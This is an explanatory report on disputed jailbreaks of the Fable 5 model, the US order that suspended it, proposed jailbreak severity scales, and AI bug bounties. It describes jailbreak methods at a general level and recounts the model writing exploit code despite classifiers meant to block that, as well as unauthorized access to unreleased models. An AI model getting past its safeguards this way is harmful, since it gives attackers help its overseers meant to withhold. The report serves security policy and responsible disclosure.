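SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Pliny said that prompting methods involving several AI agents had produced useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As evidence, Pliny offered screenshots and what was presented as Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model.

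Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a real jailbreak. In its view, Pliny had got the model to continue after a refusal, which people can do with nearly all language models. Fable 5's strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, and getting past a refusal doesn't turn them off. Anthropic also reviewed Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

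Another model could plausibly have written some of the answers. When a request touches on a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, so a user could believe they had jailbroken Fable 5 while reading Opus 4.8's answer. Only Anthropic can settle which model answered, because a screenshot isn't enough to tell and no one else has the logs.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserves the word for methods that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Most people use it more loosely, for any prompt that makes a model do something it should refuse. Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5 in the loose sense but not in Anthropic's. That would embarrass a company that had advertised its safeguards, but it would not have helped an attacker.

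### Amazon's report and the government's order

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. CNAS reports that officials also heard about jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. The published accounts don't establish whether Amazon told Anthropic before the government found out.

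Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter barred all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

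The order cut off the organizations using Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, even though a jailbreak of Fable 5 offered them very little. They were trusted partners that already had a version with fewer safeguards, and they used the model to defend software. The government restored access for a set of US organizations on June 26.

| | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Where it went | X | US officials and Anthropic |
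| Evidence | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | A report and a demonstration |
| What the model reportedly produced | Information on several sensitive subjects | A number of vulnerabilities, and code exploiting one |
| Anthropic's verdict | Not a jailbreak | A minor jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new |
| Known result | None | Suspension of both models, then a new classifier |

If Anthropic is right about both findings, neither was dangerous, and the reports led to different results because of who made them and who received them. But the evidence also differed, because other people could test Amazon's technique on other models, as Anthropic did, and nobody can do that with a screenshot, regardless of who took it.

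### The dispute over severity

The administration has said little in public about its reasons. CNAS gives the fullest account of the administration's view, which was that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak and that Anthropic had not immediately fixed it and disabled access to the model. Amazon has a large security staff and was working with Anthropic on Glasswing, so officials had good reason to take its report seriously.

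A cautious official could also have reasoned that the government did not need to be sure before acting. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. If a bypass existed, officials could not know within a few days whether it exposed only a few minor flaws or could be extended to the rest of the model's abilities. A hosted model could be restored after a pause, but an attack carried out in the meantime could not be undone. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while someone tests the technique, but a weaker one for an order that arrived without the technical details that the company best placed to investigate needed.

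Anthropic described the evidence very differently in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

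That last argument is strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If some jailbreak always exists, the decision to keep a model on the market has to depend on how much harm a jailbreak allows, not on whether one exists.

Anthropic then tested how much this jailbreak allowed. By June 30 it had found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could reproduce the code exploiting one of the vulnerabilities.

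These results are the best published evidence about severity, but they come from Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake because it had confidentially filed to go public that month, when investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic also did not say how much guidance it gave the weaker models. A model told which file contains a flaw has a far easier task than one searching a whole program. The results are convincing if the weaker models had to search as Fable 5 did, but they are weaker evidence about finding flaws if Anthropic pointed those models to the right place.

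Anthropic's own account also changed slightly. On June 12 it mentioned only the identification of known flaws. On June 30 it added that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one, but still called the work routine and defensive. A few days later, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included developing exploits. The code was probably harmless, since Haiku could also write such a demonstration. Still, Fable 5 appears to have done the kind of thing its safeguards were supposed to prevent, so "routine" is not quite an accurate description.

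Outside commentators mostly discussed the order rather than the jailbreak. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, calling the order "simply cartoonish". Ball could not tell whether it was meant to punish Anthropic or to protect national security. The suspicion of punishment had some basis, because Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, arguing that it had supplied the legal basis for the order itself by marketing its product as a weapon.

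These reactions came within hours of the order, and none addresses whether Amazon's technique was dangerous. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, is better placed to judge because she has discussed reviewing parts of Amazon's report. Resilient Cyber appears to cite her in support of Anthropic's view that the finding involved ordinary defensive work. CNAS took no side and wrote two weeks after the order that the exact severity was still contested.

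### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after Anthropic turned it off.

The repair made Fable 5 more annoying to use, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already designed the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

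It is unclear how much the new classifier improved safety. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could reproduce the flaws and the exploit. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who tries Amazon's technique today may get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The classifier would matter more if people could have extended the technique to elicit something that only Fable 5 can do.

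The 99% figure also applies to one attempt with one known technique. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic might notice the account after the first dozen attempts. But the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier works against someone who knows about it and changes the technique.

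According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order restricting the model. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place at the time of the order. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim.

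### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. For nearly two decades, software security has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it published an early draft in early July.

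The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find its level.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores up to 4, for output at the level of an expert that could have severe consequences. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort the good answers from the bad.
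- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, once someone has it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

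Capability gain counts for more than the other criteria, because a score of 0 on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. This applies the idea of marginal capability to a prompt instead of a leaked model. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a database attack that any tutorial explains is CJS-0.

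Assessors can raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when the output is severe enough by itself, when a fix is unlikely soon, or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it much worse.

The rule is needed because adding scores can hide a serious problem. A technique might be secret, difficult to use and good only for finding an unknown critical flaw in software that runs on millions of computers. It could score 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, for a total of 4. A trivial trick with middling scores on every axis could easily get a higher total.

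Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the finding would have been serious. If a jailbroken model behaves the same way today, the capability gain and the level are both 0, because every scanner can now detect the flaw.

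This makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it means a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a model that does the same thing with weaker safeguards. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI warns in the full title of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Under CJS, a company could correctly rate one jailbreak after another as informational while the help available to attackers kept growing.

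By the scale's rules, Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, since Anthropic says weaker models could match it. Yet the finding led to the first use of export controls against an AI model. The government may have overreacted, or Anthropic may have written a scale that minimizes its own recent problem. The principle behind the rating is sound, but the rating's credibility depends on whether somebody else can confirm the tests of the weaker models.

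### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, before the order ended. They overlap with Anthropic's, but CNAS did not assign them scores or explain how to combine them.

| What an assessor would ask | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What could an attacker do that they couldn't before, and how dangerous is it? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across subjects |
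| How much work is it to carry out an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it last through a long conversation or an agent's task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

The most important difference is depth, because a model that stays jailbroken through a long task can carry out much of an attack by itself. Anthropic's scale would capture some of this under capability gain and ease of weaponization, but an assessor could easily miss it. CNAS also covers biology and chemistry, while Pliny's answers about chemistry and explosives would fall outside CJS.

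CNAS was at least as concerned with who assesses jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a standing process for taking in reports, reproducing each jailbreak and its variants, and testing them on models from across the industry before officials choose a response. Officials could ask for a patch, limit access to people with verified identities, or end public access entirely. If this process had existed in June, officials could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before sending the letter.

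### A hobbyist's finding on the scale

Most of what jailbreakers post would rate very low. A screenshot of a model swearing or explaining something from a chemistry textbook doesn't help attackers. Leaked system prompts don't count at all, since Anthropic publishes its own. The rating is useful to the public as well as to Anthropic, because a journalist who sees a claimed jailbreak could ask what its capability gain is instead of relying on how either side describes it.

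The scale could also help the occasional hobbyist who finds something serious. A company that has published its criteria can't as easily dismiss a report by saying vaguely that it isn't a real jailbreak. The hobbyist could point to a particular axis and show, for example, that no downloadable model produces the same result.

However, the same technique scores higher once it is public, because posting it on X raises its discoverability score to the maximum, while a private report keeps that score low. The higher score is accurate, since a public jailbreak is more dangerous. But if companies respond according to the score, someone who wants a fast repair has a reason to post. It would help if companies also promised private reporters a repair date that didn't depend on how many other people knew about the flaw.

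A good scale also doesn't help if nobody reads the report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many subjects. His email included partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5.

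### Who should assign the score

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS, but they object that AI companies grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished rules. Companies boast that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade low. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading companies before release, and even he finds that these companies listen to his staff's findings but dispute their severity. The rule against lowering a CJS level doesn't solve this problem, because a company can get a low rating by deciding at the start that the capability gain is 0.

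The two propose that anyone who disagrees with a rating should be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to include such cases in its published statistics. This would cost little and would show if a company habitually graded reports low. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse that grades every report and tells all the affected companies and the government at the same time. CERT/CC has coordinated reports about software in a similar way since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends it reports about AI. This route would suit a hobbyist with no contacts at a company, although it depends on companies choosing to take part.

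A government assessor would have less reason to protect a company's reputation, and CAISI already tests safeguards. But the government was one of the parties in June, and its quarrel with Anthropic made many people doubt its motives. A published assessment that others could repeat would ease those doubts, whichever agency wrote it.

Security organizations are another option. The Resilient Cyber newsletter's writer would like the work to move to OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of the most serious software risks. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 by July. Its founding members include the newsletter's writer and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it is not entirely separate from the companies either. 0DIN, a firm that doesn't make the models, offers a scale in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The scale rates a technique as more severe if it works on many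 models from many companies, which Anthropic's axes don't directly measure. But 0DIN has a commercial reason to give jailbreaks high ratings.

Resilient Cyber also warns against relying too heavily on a number, whoever assigns it. The US government used to set deadlines for fixing software flaws largely by their CVSS scores, but now uses a method that considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The same jailbreak is much less serious in a shop's customer-service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers, but Anthropic's draft has no axis for where the model is running or what it can access.

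So far the companies have kept the lead in deciding how jailbreaks are rated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026). It was still a proposal on November 10. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. This would be better than each company grading itself, because rivals would have some reason to check one another's ratings. But they would all benefit from a scale that rated few jailbreaks serious enough to take a model offline.

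## Bug bounties as an authorized route

A hobbyist who finds something serious has to decide whom to tell, and some companies try to influence that choice in advance with a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under stated rules. This gives gray hats, who probe systems without permission but don't intend harm, a way to do much the same work legitimately. They become, in effect, contractors who are paid only if they find a flaw.

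### How a bounty works

Anthropic's security bounty, under rules dated May 7, 2026, covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, phishing, physical break-ins and takeovers of other people's accounts. Researchers have to label their requests with their HackerOne username, exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists, and keep none of the data they come across.

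A report must include a working demonstration that Anthropic can reproduce. Staff then check whether the flaw is real, new and within the program's scope, and how serious it is. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. If several people report the same flaw, it pays only the first. It supports researchers' right to publish, but they may not tell anyone that the flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. It also promises not to sue people who, in its own judgment, followed the rules.

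### What bounties cost in software security

In October 1995, Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who found bugs in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Mozilla began paying for security flaws in 2004, and Google did the same for Chrome in 2010. In 2016, the US Department of Defense ran Hack the Pentagon, a program of about three and a half weeks for which more than 1,400 people signed up to attack some of its public websites. They found 138 flaws that qualified for a bounty. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said an ordinary contract for the same work would have cost more than $1 million.

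In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of results from the Chrome and Firefox bounty programs. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

| Program | Total rewards | Flaws rewarded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, three years | About $580,000 | 501 | About $1,160 |
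| Firefox, three years | About $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | About $75,000 | 138 | About $540 |

According to SecurityWeek, the rewards came to $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, compared with about $500 a day for one hired developer. At that rate, the developer would cost about $550,000 over three years and would have to find about 470 flaws in Chrome or 180 in Firefox to match the bounty programs' average cost per flaw.

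Bounties look so cheap partly because the company pays only for successful searches and these figures leave out the cost of the staff who check the reports. Even at a low price per flaw, a bounty's value depends partly on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw first, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out.

Bug bounties don't pay researchers for unsuccessful searches. Most people who received a reward from Chrome or Firefox received only one. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reports that even the top six earners in one set of HackerOne data averaged $16,544 a year, for a little more than one bug a month. The security firm thought they were probably professionals earning money on the side.

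Discoveries also become rarer as a program ages. Maillart and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that the probability of finding a bug falls roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the program started. When a program is ten times as old, the probability is about 40% of what it was. Bugs found later pay more on average, but new programs still draw researchers away from old ones. Each researcher's skills and habits suit some bugs better than others. Researchers who have found the bugs that suit them therefore benefit from moving to another program, and the company needs new people who look for different things.

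### How AI companies came to pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws in the first 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*). The program excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's output. OpenAI explained that these "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to use a separate form (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The program stayed small. By the time Anthropic was working with HackerOne on its own program, OpenAI had paid for 112 flaws at an average of $503.76, according to Techopedia, or about $56,400 in total.

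In August 2024, technology companies still had no formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. In the test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants had to find one jailbreak that made the model give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype safeguards refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

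In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Partway through the week, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it later paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

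Anthropic's public challenge is good evidence that outsiders could find a universal jailbreak, but weak evidence that an open crowd is better at it than an invited group. The crowd did in a week what invited experts could not do in two months, but it faced a different version of the safeguards and fewer questions. Participants also learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a real weapon would have to find out by experiment. Anthropic deliberately left the safeguards unchanged all week, so no participant lost a promising method to a fix.

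Paid jailbreak hunting then became more private. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced an invitation-only program offering up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of another unreleased set of safeguards. In July, OpenAI (2025) offered the same amount for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks, to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI repeated these terms for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five.

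These contests avoid OpenAI's 2023 objection. A report that "the model is unsafe" is hard to triage, but staff can check whether one prompt produced answers to a fixed list of questions. However, the contests pay nothing for failures the list doesn't cover, including the unexpected ones that hobbyists are relatively good at finding.

Anthropic also used an outside bounty before it launched Fable 5. More than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. This was only moderately reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. As of June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. After the government's order, it opened a HackerOne program that accepts jailbreaks that help with hacking, so unlike the security bounty, this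 program would cover a finding like Amazon's.

### Terms in late 2026

| Program | Who can take part | What it covers | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Independent researchers | Security flaws, including access beyond a user's permissions | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety | Researchers who apply | Abuse and harm by AI agents; no ordinary jailbreaks | $7,500 |
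| OpenAI, biology | Approved applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | Universal jailbreaks, starting with GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, security | HackerOne users not under US sanctions | Flaws in infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks | No amount in the rules |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | By invitation | Jailbreaks that help with biological and similar weapons | $25,000 as of May 2025 |
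| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Security researchers | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | No amount in the announcements |

OpenAI's security rewards have grown the most. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that the maximum rose from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the latest changes raised the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses.

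OpenAI's safety bounty, opened in March, pays for problems such as hidden text that takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports that payments are limited to $7,500. In July, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward.

Outside firms also run contests. In October 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

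Anthropic lists bug bounties, along with hacking and penetration testing, among the uses that Fable 5's safeguards should block until the company can better limit them to people it trusts. A hobbyist can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 but is not supposed to use the model to hunt for bounties elsewhere.

### Which unauthorized finds a bounty could have caught

Neither Anthropic's security rules nor OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty mentions preview endpoints or leaked keys by name. OpenAI comes closer to covering them, because it handles reports of access beyond a user's permissions through its security bounty. That seems to include reaching an unreleased model by changing a web address, as people did with o1. Even so, a private report could have shortened o1's exposure by two hours at most.

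Anthropic published its current rules a month after the Discord group reached Mythos, but they indicate how it would treat a similar find today. If a hobbyist reached an unreleased model by trying a guessed address from their own account, that would be a flaw in Anthropic's infrastructure, so it would appear to be within scope. The hobbyist could stop after one harmless request, report the flaw and reasonably hope to be paid. The Discord group went much further by relying on a contractor's access, using the model for two weeks and telling a journalist.

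The contractor would have had an even weaker claim, because the rules exclude "compromises involving an insider". That exclusion sensibly keeps a company from rewarding its own vendors' staff for creating security holes and then reporting them, but it may also exclude an honest data labeler who notices that their key works on models they weren't assigned. An internal reporting channel with protection from dismissal would suit that person better than a bounty.

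The rules also work poorly for leaked keys. A finder can show that a key is public without using it, but has to use it to show that it opens an unreleased model. The rules require a working demonstration but forbid attacks on accounts that aren't the researcher's own. GitGuardian's list of xAI's private models was useful because it showed what the key could reach. A company could remove this conflict by asking people to report keys untested and offering to test them itself.

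| Case | Could a bounty have helped? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Probably, but the exposure lasted only two hours |
| OpenAI Sora | No; the testers shared their own access in protest |
| First xAI key | Yes; xAI sent GitGuardian to its bounty program, though only after 59 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possibly, if someone had stopped at once and reported it |
| LLaMA and Miqu weights | No; approved recipients apparently passed on the files |
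| Jailbreaks posted on X | Usually not; the public bounties exclude most of them |

The nearest authorized equivalent to the Mythos case involved Hacktron, a three-person security startup. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, says Hacktron was taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty in July 2026 when it found a flaw in Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's forum. With help from Claude, the team broke into the forum's server and obtained login tokens, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on other OpenAI services. The team used an employee's ChatGPT account to reach an internal code repository, which did not contain model weights. It stopped after submitting one code change to prove it had access.

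The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report and paid $6,500. Hacktron got much deeper into OpenAI's systems than the Discord group is known to have got into Anthropic's, but OpenAI heard about it from Hacktron itself. OpenAI also accepted a test that took over employees' accounts, which Anthropic's rules would apparently forbid, so researchers can't assume that what one company rewards will be safe to try at another.

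### Secrecy, vetting and pay

The people most likely to find flaws may not want to join bounty programs. OpenAI's biology bounties require participants to keep all their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret. BT6, Pliny's group of hackers, refuses work on such terms. Secrecy also deters people who report ordinary security flaws. *OpenAI – vulnerability responsible disclosure* describes a flaw that exposed other users' chat responses. The researcher, requilence, reported it but avoided the bounty because of what the researcher described as permanent secrecy agreements. For weeks requilence received only an automatic reply, so the researcher warned the public without giving the technical details.

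A ban on disclosing a prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon is easy to defend, at least while the company fixes the flaw. A ban that continues after the fix is harder to defend, because the public never learns that the safeguards failed. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) cites Telang and Hydari, who criticize some programs' lack of transparency and recommend disclosure standards that would help avoid delays in fixing flaws. OpenAI allows some reports to become public, including one by Uzonyi described below.

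Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty must give their name, affiliation and experience. That excludes anyone who wants to remain anonymous, like the source in the Mythos story, and probably discourages talented amateurs with no affiliation. Anthropic says it limits its jailbreak bounty to invited people so that it can give timely feedback. Its security bounty is easier for a pseudonymous hobbyist to use, because it works through HackerOne usernames and Anthropic promises not to publish researchers' names without consent. But its rules bar anyone living in a country under US sanctions.

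Anthropic also has a form where anyone can report universal jailbreaks that help with biological threats, including ones they have only seen on social media or a forum. The page with the form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, mentions no payment. The company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, so it may learn of a hobbyist's find even if the hobbyist doesn't report it.

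Bounties often pay poorly for the effort involved. The prizes in Anthropic's public challenge averaged about $15 per hour of participants' time, but nearly all participants won nothing. OpenAI paid Hacktron less than $2,200 per person and said the reward was for the flaw in its own systems, not for the attack on Discourse. Two months later, OpenAI raised its rewards and topped up payments from the previous 30 days, but Hacktron had been paid too early to qualify.

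Higher rewards should matter more to professionals, who can choose what to work on, than to people who jailbreak for fun, but may still persuade a hobbyist to write up a find properly. The hobbyist has to value the bounty more than the alternatives, such as showing off the find or continuing to use it. Someone who reports access to an unreleased model is certain to lose that access but may not get a reward, because that depends on how the company interprets its own rules.

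### Reports written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose staff need half an hour to check a report. If one report in 20 is real, they spend 10 hours for each real flaw they find. If AI-written reports reduce that to one in 100, they spend 50 hours and take much longer to get to a serious warning.

Anthropic requires a working demonstration and closes false or purely theoretical reports from AI or automated scanners. OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports, including those with reliable demonstrations. Both approaches are better than refusing any report that involved AI, which would have excluded Hacktron's. But they put amateurs at a disadvantage, because an amateur may notice a system behaving strangely without knowing how to reproduce the behavior.

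Strict triage can also miss real flaws. In *CRITICAL DATA BREACH*, Uzonyi (2026) reported that ChatGPT had exposed other people's private information. Such reports are hard to judge because a chatbot can invent a plausible medical record. Uzonyi alleges that triage failed. OpenAI eventually reopened the reports, accepted the flaw as top priority and paid $2,000.

### Early access as a reward

Many enthusiasts want to use a new model more than they want a few hundred dollars. A bounty that pays people like the Discord group to give up their access doesn't satisfy that interest, but supervised access might. The company can log what these users do and withdraw access if they break the rules, and the users have a reason to report flaws if doing so gets them invited back.

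Anthropic has advertised early access to attract participants to its jailbreak bounties. But in May 2025, participants got early access to new safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the public could already use. This would interest a jailbreaker more than a leak hunter, who wants to see the next model.

Companies sometimes let the public try an unreleased model. In spring 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" on a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Enthusiasts could use it without a stolen login and argue about who had made it. OpenAI's new bounty terms also include short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features. By contrast, Anthropic's terms treat flaws in newly released previews as less central for the first month, when enthusiasts are most curious.

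Early access can also go wrong, as it did when the artists who tested Sora gave their access away in protest. An approved preview directs people's curiosity into authorized testing only if they think the terms are fair.

Open previews do not solve the problem for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, because companies are least able to offer leak hunters the models that attract them most. Project Glasswing admits organizations. Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers that restrict its models' answers, but only after manually reviewing whether their organization is legitimate and how well it protects information. A group of friends on Discord would be unlikely to pass that review.

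## The law and the norms of gray-hat research

A hobbyist who tests a company's systems outside a bounty program has no agreement with the company to rely on. The consequences depend on the law and on norms that security researchers developed over about thirty years.

### From full disclosure to fixed deadlines

In the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw usually told the vendor or CERT/CC and waited. Some vendors took months to respond, and some never did. In 1993, frustrated researchers started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw, often with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that vendors acted only when flaws became public, and that users needed the details to protect themselves. Vendors replied that publishing the details helped attackers. In 2001, after a series of destructive worms, Scott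 Culp of Microsoft's security response center called full disclosure "information anarchy".

As a compromise, CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would publish flaws after 45 days whether or not the vendor had fixed them. This developed into coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Microsoft adopted the term in 2010 in place of "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

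Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, set the best-known deadline in 2014. A vendor gets 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. Since 2021, the team has usually waited 30 days after an on-time fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it.

The 90-day disclosure deadline does not suit most of the cases in this report. A company can close an open route to a hosted model in hours, so a finder who waits three months to mention it has not behaved well. A weakness that comes from how a model was trained may take longer than 90 days to fix. Nobody can repair copied weights, so the deadline has no purpose for them.

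### The prosecution of Andrew Auernheimer

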